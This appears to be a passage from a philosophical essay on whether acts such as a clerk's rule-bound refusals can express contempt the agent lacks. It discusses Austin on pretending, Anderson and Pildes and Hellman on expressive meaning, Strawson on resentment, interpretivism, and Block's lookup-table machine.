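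The pattern reading has the opposite fault of counting too much behaviour as enacting an attitude. The woman who stays at home to protect her mother behaves as a callous daughter would, at least until visiting time is over. A turnstile that happened to jam whenever a villager pushed it would fit the pattern of contempt quite well. To avoid these results, a defender of the pattern reading has to look at more than one act, including whether the daughter telephones and whether she visits once she has recovered. The defender will probably also want to restrict the reading to agents who act for reasons, and to include those reasons in the pattern. The pattern reading then comes much closer to the causal one, though it still allows someone to treat another person on one occasion just as contempt would require, without being contemptuous.

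### Breaking the furniture

In the 1950s, Errol Bedford denied that anger is a feeling, so he had to explain in some other way how real anger differs from pretence. He appealed to behaviour, arguing that pretence has limits. On his view, a man who is acting angry and goes so far as to smash the furniture is no longer pretending, and it is useless for him to say afterwards that he did not feel angry.

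Austin (1958) disagreed in *Pretending*. He imagined a man who scowls, stamps and then bites the carpet, seriously damaging it. Someone pretending to be angry might do this to be convincing if a great deal depended on the deception and the furniture was insured or belonged to somebody else. The amount of damage therefore does not settle whether someone is angry, especially since a man who really is angry may do nothing conspicuous. Austin also pointed out that someone can stop merely pretending to be something without becoming it, as when a party guest told to pretend to be a hyena bites a piece out of Austin's calf.

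Suppose a man who is not angry breaks his hostess's chairs to convince the other guests that he is. On the causal reading he does not enact anger, because no anger led him to do it. On the pattern reading the answer depends on how much of his conduct has to match an angry man's. Bayne (2003), in *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending*, reports that Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Austin, identified four main features of anger: an object, an expression, feelings and aims. The pretender has only the expression. Nobody has offended him, his aim is to be believed, and he would presumably stop if the other guests left the room. He therefore enacts anger if a few minutes of matching conduct is enough, but not if what he would do in other circumstances must match too.

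A man who breaks his hostess's chairs to fake anger really does disregard her interest in her property. Austin describes a man who pretends to behave vulgarly, to amuse people, at a party where even pretending to behave vulgarly is vulgar. Disregard is like vulgarity in this respect and unlike anger, because a person can disregard someone's interests while thinking entirely about something else.

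The man certainly cares too little about the chairs that evening. But if an attitude is a set of dispositions, one evening is not enough to show that he has an attitude of disregard. He may have looked after his hostess's house for years and be horrified the next morning. If so, he has enacted disregard for her without holding it as an attitude. This seems to be the most plausible case of enacting an attitude that one lacks, because disregard consists largely in failing to take things into account, and anyone can do that on a particular occasion.

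### What the rulebook clerk enacts

Austin notes that people may behave like an angry man without being angry or pretending to be. They may have odd manners, be strangely insensitive or not be paying attention to what they are doing. The rulebook clerk is not pretending either, and on the causal reading he does not enact any contempt of his own. At most he enacts the contempt of whoever wrote the rule, if they felt any. On the pattern reading he more closely resembles a contemptuous man, but only while he is at the counter and the rule is in force. Even then, he refuses villagers because the rule requires it, whereas a contemptuous man would refuse them because he thought they were not worth a permit.

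Suppose a colleague has to follow the same rulebook, but she tells each villager how to appeal and has written to the council to ask why the rule exists. She issues the same refusals, but few villagers would call her conduct contemptuous. Their objection to the rulebook clerk therefore cannot be to the refusals alone. They more likely object that he has never asked what the rule is for. He does not treat its effect on the villagers as a reason to do anything, even to ask a question.

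A contemptuous clerk would not have asked either, but neither would a lazy one or one in awe of rulebooks. "Indifferent" therefore describes what the clerk enacts better than "contemptuous". A villager who says "he treated us as if we didn't matter" is right, and the clerk's friendliness at a wedding does not change that. Defending "contemptuous" requires something besides the clerk's reasons and pattern of conduct, such as the public standard by which Anderson and Pildes think we should judge what actions mean.

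### Signs and conduct compared

Conduct is harder to take back than an insincere apology. If the boy who kicked his sister says "I'm sorry" without meaning it, he can withdraw the apology and leave her no worse off than before he spoke. The guest who bit Austin's calf could plead that he was only pretending to be a hyena, but the calf would still be injured. However, some of what people suffer from conduct depends on the agent's reasons. In the hospital example, each mother goes without a visitor, but only one of them has been slighted.

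Conduct can also fail to express an attitude that the agent holds. Anderson and Pildes mention a bumbling lover who shows his love so awkwardly that he drives the other person away, though he is sincere and breaks no rule of language.

| | Conventional signs | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on convention | A sign expresses an attitude only where a community uses it so. | Ignoring someone's needs requires no convention, though local customs affect what people expect of one another. |
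| Possibility of insincerity | It is easy to say "we regret" without regret. | People can fake an attitude by their conduct, but they really do whatever they do to others in the process. |
| What counts as failure | The speaker uses the wrong sign, or uses the right one without the attitude it calls for. | The agent acts on a reason that the attitude would not supply, or acts on the right reason clumsily. |
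| What the person affected has suffered | An insult or a false assurance, which may change nothing else. | The treatment itself, such as a lost permit or a broken chair, and sometimes a slight that depends on the agent's reasons. |

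## Whether context settles what an act expresses

If the rulebook clerk's refusals are contemptuous, something other than his state of mind must make them so. The likeliest candidate is their setting, including the town's history with the river villages and what a refusal ordinarily means there. Externalism about expression is the view that facts outside an agent's mind help determine which attitude an act expresses. It differs from externalism about the content of thoughts, the view that a thinker's surroundings help determine what the thoughts are about.

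A mild form of externalism about expression is hard to deny. Justice Thurgood Marshall remarked that a sign reading "men only" looks very different on a bathroom door and on a courthouse door. Hellman (2014) quotes the remark in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* and compares two rules about bus seating. Cities in the segregated South made black passengers sit at the back, which was plainly an insult. If a school district made teenagers sit at the back and young children near the driver, nobody would think the rule insulted teenagers, because they like the back and society doesn't shut them out of everything else.

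But the people who made these two seating rules presumably had very different attitudes, so the comparison doesn't show that context alone can settle what an act expresses. The contentious claim is that context can make an act contemptuous even when the agent has no contempt.

### A public standard

Anderson and Pildes make this claim, after first distinguishing expression from causation and from communication. In their view, an act can express an attitude that did not cause it. Their main example is a law denying black citizens the vote, passed by lawmakers who feel no contempt and only want to please white constituents.

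Anderson and Pildes define communicating an attitude as expressing it with the intention that others recognise the attitude by recognising that intention. Suppose your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn. They express disregard for you, but they aren't trying to tell you anything. If they dump the bottles conspicuously, as a declaration of enmity, they also communicate their attitude. If a storm knocks over their bin and blows the bottles onto your lawn, the litter is the same, but nobody has expressed an attitude.

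What an act expresses therefore doesn't depend on which attitude caused it or on what anyone was trying to communicate. Anderson and Pildes propose a public standard instead, and they deny that anyone in particular, including the agent, has the final say about it. In one of their examples, a white guest arriving at a hotel hands his car keys to a black man standing by the entrance. The man's suit and briefcase should make it clear that he isn't a valet, but the guest doesn't notice them because he assumes that a black man in that spot must be there to park cars. The guest has insulted him, even if he sincerely protests that he meant no offence.

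The people affected by an act can't settle what it expresses either. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a traffic barrier in Memphis that closed an all-white enclave to through traffic, most of whose drivers were black, although black residents had testified that the barrier humiliated them. Anderson and Pildes take no position on whether the ruling was correct, but they agree that such testimony can't settle what a barrier means.

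Even general agreement does not settle what an act expresses. American businessmen used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this was compatible with respect. Anderson and Pildes maintain that the habit was insulting even before people generally recognised it as such, because it broke the norms of professional conduct that the men observed among themselves and fitted a tradition of keeping women out of responsible jobs. On their view, the members of a community may not yet recognise what an act means, but they must be able to do so if they examine their own practices closely enough. A proposed interpretation has to make sense given the community's other practices, its history and its shared meanings.

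Anderson and Pildes describe three ways in which an act's public meaning can depart from what the agent meant. People may act thoughtlessly, like teenagers who sound a car horn late at night to call a friend without considering the neighbours' sleep. They may be ignorant of a convention, like a foreign visitor who doesn't know that not shaking hands is disrespectful. They may also have attitudes they haven't noticed, like a book reviewer who keeps interpreting a novel in ways that make its author look simple-minded, unaware that she holds him in contempt.

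One can set out the argument like this:

1. An act can express an attitude that did not cause it.
2. An act can express an attitude that nobody meant to communicate.
3. What an act expresses depends on how it is best interpreted in light of the community's practices, history and shared meanings.
4. The best interpretation sometimes finds an attitude that the agent does not hold.
5. So an act can express an attitude that the agent does not hold.

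Premises 3 and 4 are enough for the conclusion. The other two rule out the accounts on which the agent's mind would determine what an act expresses.

### Testing the premises

The example of the lawmakers supports premise 1 less clearly than it seems to. The lawmakers do not feel contempt, but Anderson and Pildes define an attitude as a set of dispositions, including dispositions to weigh reasons. Lawmakers who will trade away other people's votes to keep their own seats give those people very little weight, so they may have much of the attitude of contempt without the feeling. Contempt also helped to cause the law, since the white constituents felt it and the lawmakers were trying to please them.

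We can repair the example by supposing that the lawmakers misread an opinion poll and their constituents never wanted the law, and that the lawmakers honestly but wrongly believe it will soon lapse and hardly anyone will lose a vote. It is then hard to find contempt in anybody. Yet the black citizens who lose the vote still seem entitled to call the law contemptuous, given who has been stopped from voting before and why. Someone could answer that they should call it only unjust, but I doubt that many of them would agree.

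Premise 2 is secure, but it does not rule out the view that only real attitudes can show. The careless neighbours communicate nothing, but they really do disregard you, so theirs is a case of a real attitude showing without anyone meaning to show it.

Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, points out that Anderson and Pildes also describe expressing a mental state as bringing it into the open, which conflicts with Premise 3. An act can bring a state into the open only if the state exists, so if a man's sigh expresses his misery, he is miserable. Green defends this factive idea of expression. But if interpreters construct the meaning of an act from outside, the state doesn't have to exist.

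Blackburn observes that Anderson and Pildes could give up the idea that expression reveals a mental state, since we do say that a person can express a belief she doesn't hold by doing what would normally indicate it. But he thinks their reliance on certain court cases rules this out. In those cases, judges look behind the official reasons for a decision to find the purpose that actually governed it, and a purpose can't govern the decisions of people who don't have it.

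The villagers can make a weaker claim than a court. They can say that refusing them in that way, in that town, is contemptuous, without claiming that contempt governed the clerk's decisions. Premise 3 still stands if we read it this way, but we can then no longer infer anything about what produced the refusal from the claim that it expressed contempt.

That leaves premise 4, which depends on the three departures. The case of the book reviewer doesn't support it. She holds the author in contempt and hasn't noticed, so anyone who calls her contemptuous of him is right. The same is probably true of the hotel guest, because he holds his assumption about black men near hotel doors whether or not he has ever put it into words.

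The example of the foreign visitor is the best support for premise 4. Even if he admires the man whose hand he doesn't shake, he has done something disrespectful by local standards. But a handshake is a conventional sign, so his case is close to that of someone who uses a slur without knowing what it conveys. The example doesn't show that ordinary conduct, with no sign involved, can have a meaning that doesn't come from the agent's mind.

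The example of teenagers sounding a car horn in the evening is a better guide to conduct. Blackburn remarks that they aren't acting on any principle about their neighbours' interests. If they have a principle, it is something like greeting friends noisily. They may be considerate on other evenings and be embarrassed when a light goes on across the road. If so, they are like the man who broke his hostess's chairs, in that they acted inconsiderately without having a settled attitude of disregard.

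The rulebook clerk is more like the teenagers than the visitor. He knows the local customs but has given no thought to how his rule affects people. Taken alone, this makes his refusals inconsiderate. Whether they are contemptuous depends on the town. Suppose that for generations it kept river villagers out of its market, made them use a separate well, and joked about their smell. A rule that turns away only villagers fits that history, and so does a clerk who applies it without explanation. Suppose instead that the villages lie in another county, which has its own market and turns away traders from the town under the same arrangement. The clerk could say, do and think exactly the same things, and his refusals would not be contemptuous. If this is right, context can make the difference between an inconsiderate act and a contemptuous one.

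### Demeaning people, whatever the motive

Hellman similarly argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean someone, an act must express that the person is less worthy of concern or respect than others, and whoever performs it must have the power to put that person down. A boss can give an employee an order even if the employee ignores it, but an employee who tries to order the boss to do something only makes a rude request, even if the boss complies. Likewise, a person without power can insult someone but cannot demean them.

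On Hellman's account, an act can demean someone without the actor having a particular motive or the person demeaned having a particular feeling. Hellman defends this view against the law professor Bruce Ackerman, who holds that the wrong of segregation is humiliation and that victims must acquiesce to be humiliated. Rosa Parks did not acquiesce when she refused to move to the back of a bus in Montgomery, Alabama. Nelson Mandela kept his dignity when his jailers made black prisoners wear short trousers, the dress of boys, while prisoners of other races wore long ones. According to Hellman, the city demeaned Parks and the prison demeaned Mandela, although neither was humiliated.

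Hellman's account treats the refusals by the two clerks in the permit offices alike. Each clerk exercises the town's power, and if the refusals express that villagers matter less than other people, they demean the villagers whichever clerk issues them. Neither condition mentions a mind, so in principle a program's refusals might meet them too. The condition about power is irrelevant to whether an act expresses contempt, however, since a villager who spits at a clerk's feet expresses contempt without having any power over him.

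Hellman recognises that some wrongful acts have no clear symbolic meaning. An employer who turns down a disabled applicant because adapting the workplace would cost too much doesn't seem to be expressing anything. Hellman therefore adds that people can also express disrespect in a less symbolic way, by failing to give someone's interests adequate consideration. A child who leaves dirty dishes around the kitchen disrespects the parent who has to cook there, though not gravely. When someone's ability to work or to marry is at stake, the same kind of failure may be serious enough to demean them.

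This addition fits the case of the rulebook clerk, because a trader's living depends on the permit and the clerk has given that no thought. But it also makes the account depend more on the agent. Whether an agent gave a person's interests adequate consideration depends at least partly on how the agent decided, whereas whether a bus rule is a badge of inferiority depends on the surrounding society.

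Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, argues that people who think intentions make discrimination wrong are confusing a judgment of the act with a judgment of the actor. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gives an example of the difference. A doctor is jealous of a former colleague, who is now his patient and in terrible pain. He gives the patient a painkiller that he believes will be fatal at the dose required, but the drug is safe. The doctor is clearly a bad man, but giving the patient that drug was right.

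Hellman acknowledges that discrimination is harder to separate from the agent's mind, because often no particular outcome is required. Someone selling a house may turn down a buyer for having bad credit, or decide not to sell at all, but may not turn down a buyer for being black, so only the seller's motive seems to make the difference. Hellman replies that what matters is whether the buyer's race affected the decision, which it can do without the seller wanting or intending it to. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen because even a director with the best intentions may hear a player differently after seeing who is playing.

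This is a good argument against making intentions decisive, but the agent's mind still matters, because whether race affected a decision is a fact about how the agent made it. Hellman accepts this and denies only that the agent's aims matter. One has to go back to the bus and the short trousers for a theory that puts the whole meaning of an act outside the agent.

### One word for several relations

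The legal scholar Matthew Adler criticised expressive theories of law, and Anderson and Pildes replied that he had confused expression with communication. In *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler answers that they were talking about different things, because "expression" is "profoundly ambiguous". A theory about what law expresses might concern a legal decision's linguistic meaning, which is the kind a sentence has, a non-linguistic kind of meaning that the philosopher Paul Grice described, the decision's effect on the culture, or the attitudes it expresses. A decision could express attitudes without having either kind of meaning or affecting the culture. Adler had criticised only theories of linguistic meaning.

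Anderson and Pildes give persuasive examples against reducing expression to language. They show that people can express an attitude without stating it, and that stating it doesn't always succeed in expressing it. Suppose a judge tells a man convicted of a vicious crime that his act was horrific and that the state condemns him, then releases him without punishment. The public will conclude that the judge didn't mean it. Or suppose a well-meaning government puts up signs at public toilets saying that Jews are welcome. By drawing attention to the visitors' religion, the signs may express embarrassment about having them there.

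The word "express" is also ambiguous. As Adler reads Anderson and Pildes, a person can express contempt either by being moved by it or by negligently doing something that others can properly interpret as contemptuous. The clerk who despises the villagers expresses contempt in the first way, and her rule-following colleague does so, at most, in the second. If one word covers both, a speaker can show that the colleague expressed contempt in the second way and then draw conclusions that are justified only if he expressed it in the first.

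Anderson and Pildes could say that this is harmless, since a rule against treating people with contempt might sensibly forbid both, just as a rule against causing injury covers assault and careless driving. But nobody infers from a careless driver's conviction that he wanted to hurt anyone. The villagers can call the rulebook clerk's refusals "contemptuous" if they are equally careful about what they infer from the word.

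### Whose interpretation counts

An appeal to the public meaning of an act assumes that the act has a single public meaning. Blackburn denies this for contested cases, in which he thinks there are only different groups' interpretations of what was done. His worry begins with how easily an act can fit an attitude. Kant imagined a shopkeeper who gives a child the right change out of self-interest. The act accords with a principle of honesty, but honesty isn't his motive. Blackburn's own example is a rule that at eleven each morning one must either have a coffee or shout racist insults. His coffee break complies with this rule, although he has never followed it. Since a similar rule could be made up for any act, every act would express something vile if acts expressed every attitude they fitted.

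Interpreters who look at context can dismiss the coffee example, because nothing in our practices or history connects coffee with racial abuse, but serious disagreements are harder to settle this way. In 2012 a US federal appeals court held that a California amendment limiting marriage to opposite-sex couples sent a message that gay and lesbian people were of lesser worth. Its supporters answered that the amendment expressed a view about same-sex unions, not about the people in them. Hellman holds that a judge must decide which interpretation of such a law is best in its culture, but suggests that the court may have overstated its point. People commonly know that opposition to same-sex marriage often comes from religious conviction, so one could plausibly interpret the amendment as disparaging gay and lesbian people without denying their equal moral worth.

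American judges tried for decades to apply a standard of this kind. In *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a nativity scene in the Christmas display of the city of Pawtucket, Rhode Island. The Constitution forbids government to establish a religion, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed asking whether the city had endorsed Christianity, which became known as the endorsement test. In her view, what a statement means to its audience depends partly on the speaker's intention and partly on the statement's "objective" meaning in the community, so a court had to examine both. She later explained that the judge should take the perspective of a hypothetical observer who is reasonable and informed.

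The imaginary observer keeps the meaning of a display from depending on the most or least sensitive passer-by. But judges must still decide what the observer knows and finds reasonable, and they may disagree about that just as they disagree about the display. O'Connor concluded that Pawtucket had not endorsed Christianity, while four of her colleagues would have ruled the display unconstitutional. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), which concerned a football coach who prayed on the field after school games, the Supreme Court declared that it had abandoned the endorsement test and told judges to look to historical practices and understandings instead.

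The Court's decision doesn't refute externalism. A court has to give rulings that officials can predict, so it may drop a test as unworkable without denying that nativity scenes mean something. Still, if public meanings were easy to establish, experienced judges would probably have agreed about them more often.

Blackburn makes two helpful suggestions, though neither gives a single answer in every case. One is to ask why we want to know what an act expresses. Mark Twain's language may have expressed liberal attitudes to race in his day, but many people now find it racist. Someone judging Twain should consider what the words meant then, while someone choosing books for a school should consider what they mean now. By the same reasoning, a villager who accuses the clerk of treating her with contempt should rely on what refusals currently mean in that town.

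Blackburn also suggests a stricter standard of proof. He proposes it for attributing beliefs and goals to groups, but one could adapt it to the meaning of acts. The best available interpretation may still be more likely wrong than right. If one hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 and eight others have a probability of 0.1 each, the first is the best, but it is four times as likely to be wrong as right. Blackburn would attribute a belief to a group only if we cannot credibly make sense of what the group openly affirms without that belief.

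Segregated buses pass this kind of test. The legal scholar Charles Black thought the proper answer to anyone who denied what segregation meant was to laugh. The California amendment might not pass, and the clerk's refusals pass only if the town's history leaves no other credible interpretation. If several interpretations remain credible, a villager can honestly say only that the refusals were contemptuous as she and her neighbours understand them. The clerk still has reason to take that seriously, but he isn't obliged to agree.

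### Harm, motive and meaning

Some critics accept that acts have public meanings but deny that those meanings matter morally. On this view, the villagers were wronged only because they were harmed, by losing their permits and perhaps some self-respect. *No Disrespect* distinguishes such harm-based accounts of discrimination from disrespect-based ones. It sets Hellman's account aside, saying that the arguments against it seem overwhelmingly strong.

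Hellman's best reply concerns psychological harm. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court relied on findings that segregated schools made black children feel inferior. Hellman observes that if the wrong lies in such feelings, judges need evidence of how children feel. Yet Parks could complain about the bus rule even if it never lowered her self-respect. A defender of the harm-based account can answer that Parks also lost her seat and that the police arrested her, so her case doesn't show that a wrong can occur without harm.

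Anderson and Pildes discuss Richmond, Virginia, which annexed some of its surroundings around 1970, reducing the black share of its population from 52% to 42%. The city then changed its council elections so that black voters had power in proportion to their numbers. In 1975 the Supreme Court found this outcome lawful, but held that the annexation would be invalid if its purpose had been to discriminate. Anderson and Pildes conclude that expressing contempt can be wrong even when the material effects are acceptable.

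The Richmond case counts against the view that only effects matter. But it supports an appeal to motive at least as well as an appeal to public meaning, because the Court wanted to know the city's actual purpose. Blackburn's point about purposes applies here, since a purpose that only an outside interpreter attributes to the city is not one for which the city acted.

*No Disrespect* examines the kind of disrespect that involves giving another person's moral status too little weight when making a decision. This doesn't require hostility or a low opinion of anyone, because disrespect can consist in lacking an attitude. The rulebook clerk may therefore be disrespectful in fact, and not only by the town's standards, if he gave the villagers' interests too little weight when he decided to apply the rule without question. But that depends on how he made the decision, which one can't establish by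 studying the town.

These objections concern why an act is wrong, so a villager could accept any of them and still call the refusals contemptuous. The refusals might be wrong because they ruin people, and contemptuous because of their place in the town's history. The objections do cast doubt on whether the contemptuous meaning is a *further* wrong, for which the clerk would owe something even if the permits turned out to be worthless. Blackburn is wary of calling it a harm. He roughly defines an expressive harm as something said or done that gives a person who cares about its object reason to protest. The villagers seem to have such a reason, but a reason to protest against an act is not by itself a reason to condemn the person who did it.

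### From the act to the agent

"That was contemptuous, so you are contemptuous" is a bad inference if externalism is true. Inferring the clerk's attitude from his act requires the further premise that the attitude helped to produce the act. Anderson and Pildes have to deny that expression requires this causal link, because they hold that lawmakers can express contempt without having any. So the more a villager relies on the town's history to show that a refusal was contemptuous, the less anyone can learn about the clerk from her argument. It might still be reasonable to suspect him of contempt, but that would depend on other evidence about him.

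Strawson's account of resentment explains why the difference matters to the people on both sides of the counter. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he argues that resentment is a reaction to the quality of another person's will towards us, whether ill will or indifference. So it matters whether the person who trod on my hand was trying to help me, and we soften when we hear that he didn't mean to, hadn't realised, or was pushed. These pleas deny that he acted from the kind of will that would deserve resentment. They accept that he caused the injury, and they don't suggest that he is someone nobody could sensibly resent, like a very small child.

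Such a plea fully excuses the foreign visitor. His host was right to think that refusing a handshake is disrespectful there, but should stop resenting the refusal on learning that the visitor didn't know this. The plea only partly excuses the hotel guest, who didn't mean to insult anyone but handed over his keys because of an assumption of his own. The man in the suit may fairly resent him for that assumption.

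The clerk can truthfully tell the villagers that he doesn't despise them, and they should then stop resenting him for contempt. They may still resent him for indifference, which Strawson counts among the things people resent, because he never asked what his rule was for. They can defend the agent attribution "You didn't care what happened to us", but not "You despise us".

They may also demand an apology, which the clerk can give without lying or confessing to contempt. He can say that he treated them in a way anyone in the town would recognise as contemptuous, that he should have seen this, and that he is sorry. A person can sincerely regret that an act expressed an attitude he did not hold, as the hotel guest might when he takes back his keys.

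If the villagers explain all this to the clerk and he still refuses, he can no longer plead that he hadn't realised, and his refusal is better evidence of his will than the earlier ones were. Even then, he may be refusing because he is afraid of losing his job, or because he thinks a clerk has no business questioning rules, rather than out of contempt. The villagers would have to find out which, and they can't do that from the meaning his refusals have in the town.

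## Whether behaviour can make an attitude real

The villagers might be able to learn whether the clerk despises them from his conduct, if they could see enough of it, but not from the town's history. Suppose they knew everything he does at the counter, at home and at weddings, and everything he would do if the rule changed or a villager married his daughter. Suppose too that contempt explained all this better than anything else could. Interpretivists think it would then make no sense to ask whether he *really* despised them. On their view, an agent that behaves in every way as if it held an attitude does hold it. If they are right, seeing too little of an agent is the only reason people could attribute an attitude it lacks.

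### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has no dictionary, translator or prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. He called the interpreter's task radical interpretation. It is difficult because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. The interpreter could work out either one from the other, but starts out knowing neither.

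Davidson's solution goes roughly as follows.

1. The interpreter finds out which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, one can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it says.
2. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about things in plain view. This assumption is the principle of charity.
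3. The interpreter can then match sentences to circumstances. If German speakers say "Schnee ist weiss" while pointing to fresh snow, the sentence is probably true if and only if snow is white.
4. The interpreter tests each match against the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* considers a theory on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Both halves are true, so that sentence alone doesn't refute the theory, but anyone who takes "Schnee" to mean grass will be puzzled when speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!"
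5. Where the results make the speaker look absurd, the interpreter revises a meaning or attributes an understandable mistake.

Charity in this sense means treating a speaker's beliefs as largely true and consistent, because an interpreter could not say what they were about if nearly all of them were false or contradictory. This does not require kindness. A charitable interpreter can still conclude that someone is contemptuous, and could easily make sense of the clerk who despises the villagers.

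Davidson also held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. This claim closes the gap between behaviour and belief. It doesn't support the villagers' view that the rulebook clerk despises them, because a fully informed interpreter would also know how he behaves at weddings.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, reaches a similar view by asking how we predict behaviour. Sometimes we rely on what a thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Sometimes we rely on what it is designed to do, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. With people, we usually adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat the person as a rational agent, work out what they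 ought to believe and want given their situation, and predict that they will do whatever would get them what they want if their beliefs were true.

We normally assume that people believe the truths that matter to them if they have had a chance to learn them, and that they want things like food, comfort and survival. Strange beliefs need a special explanation. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits were birds, and said "Damn!" when the biologist said no. Dennett thinks we would need a bit of a story before accepting that the man had believed rabbits were birds.

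Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". This seems to let in too much. For example, we could explain why a lectern never moves by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this tells us nothing about the lectern that we didn't already know. He is more willing to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, but he doubts that its states are about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. If it could also see people shivering, knew that Winnipeg is cold in December and shopped around for fuel, it would be much harder to suppose that its states were about anything but the temperature of the room.

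Another objection, from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is that Dennett's view makes belief depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict our every movement without supposing that we believed anything. Dennett replies that if they saw only the movements, they would miss a real pattern in human affairs. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and all of them will have much the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

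The adviser who tells villagers to treat the rulebook clerk as though he despised them is using the intentional stance, and the clerk refuses them as predicted. Dennett need not call the clerk contemptuous, however, because his test is which interpretation best predicts the clerk's behaviour as a whole. If we suppose instead that the clerk wants to do his job and believes that the rule binds him, we predict the same refusals and also the permits he will issue the morning after the council repeals the rule.

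### People who fit an attitude only in part

Dispositionalists also explain attitudes by what an agent would do, but put less weight on interpretation. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes a narrow version, which counts dispositions to act and to have other mental states, from a wide version, which adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel holds the wide version.

Suppose a market inspector says that river villagers are as honest as anyone, means it, and argues with friends who disagree. But she counts the coins twice when a villager pays, and when a purse goes missing she suspects the villagers first. On Schwitzgebel's view, she is a borderline case of someone who believes the villagers are honest, because she has only some of the dispositions that go with that belief. There need be no hidden belief that settles the matter. Once we know what she would say, feel and do, there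 is nothing more to find out, just as there may be no further fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

The inspector's suspicion affects whom she accuses, so it is part of how she reasons. This is a reason to doubt that she believes the villagers are honest and merely has a bad habit, like someone who flinches at a spider they know is harmless. A villager who wants to warn the neighbours would do better to tell them about the coins and the purse than to say what the inspector believes.

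Lacking an attitude can therefore be a matter of degree. The rulebook clerk gives the villagers' interests little weight, as a contemptuous person would, but he has hardly any of the other dispositions that make up contempt. Saying that he lacks contempt is still much more accurate than saying that he has some.

### Hiding pain and faking it

Other philosophers think that a state of mind can occur without any of the behaviour that usually accompanies it, and that the behaviour can occur without the state. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) attacked logical behaviourism, which originally held that we can translate all talk about the mind into talk about actual and possible behaviour. He compared pain to polio. After researchers discovered the virus that causes polio, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease, because doctors had used the word "polio"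 for whatever normally caused the symptoms, not for the symptoms themselves. Putnam argued that pain, similarly, is what normally causes people to wince and groan, and that a cause can occur without its usual effects.

Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" who think it important never to show pain. They feel it and dislike it as much as we do, but they report it in pleasant, well-modulated voices and never flinch. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who won't talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them might think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family.

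A behaviourist might object that nobody could ever test whether the super-super-spartans were in pain. Putnam answered that behaviour isn't the only evidence. If scientists could decode waves from human brains into coherent English that matched people's thoughts, and the same method worked on the super-super-spartans, it would be unreasonable to deny that they were in pain.

*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* defends a weak form of behaviourism. Behaviourists have typically claimed only that pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain moans. Putnam's own story provides such a difference, since he imagines a super-spartan who gives up the ideology and begins to show pain in the normal way. But we can't describe this disposition without mentioning what the super-spartan believes and values, so Putnam was right that no particular behaviour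 follows from pain alone. Interpretivists can accept this, because they attribute beliefs and desires together, based on everything the agent would do.

People can hide a state of mind, so behaviour isn't necessary for it. Cases where someone shows the behaviour without the state are more relevant to attitudes that an agent lacks. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, mentions perfect pain-pretenders, who feel no pain but are disposed to behave just as people in pain do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) likewise mentions skilled actors who could perfect such a disposition. If such people are possible, no pattern of behaviour is enough for pain.

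The man who broke his hostess's chairs to fake anger would presumably have stopped when the other guests left. A perfect pretender never stops, even when alone. We can easily imagine someone pretending this way to be in pain, with all the groaning and none of the feeling. It is much harder to imagine with belief. Suppose a man pretends to believe that a bridge is unsafe. He takes the long way round when nobody is watching, forbids his children to cross, and swims the river instead of using the bridge when there is a fire behind him. After enough of this, it is difficult to say what would make it true that he doesn't believe the bridge is unsafe. Perhaps he tells himself silently that it is safe, but if he would never act on that thought, it seems more like a phrase he repeats than something he believes.

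Contempt seems to lie somewhere between pain and belief. Someone might overlook the villagers and discount their interests all his life without ever feeling scorn or irritation towards them. He would have most of what Anderson and Pildes include in an attitude towards a person, but not the emotions.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The case of the bridge suggests that nobody could fake a belief perfectly. Block, however, describes an unintelligent machine that pretends perfectly to be intelligent, although it is similarly hard to see how anything could do this.

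The machine holds typed conversations that last up to an hour. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints the next sentence. When the visitor replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and repeats the process.

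The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The person's brilliant moves all come from the grandmasters. Block thinks his argument also applies to behaviour other than conversation. If a robot's senses could distinguish only a finite number of inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for every sequence of inputs.

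Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the agent produces it. He argues that looking up replies in a list is not a way of being intelligent, but he allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their psychology were very different from ours.

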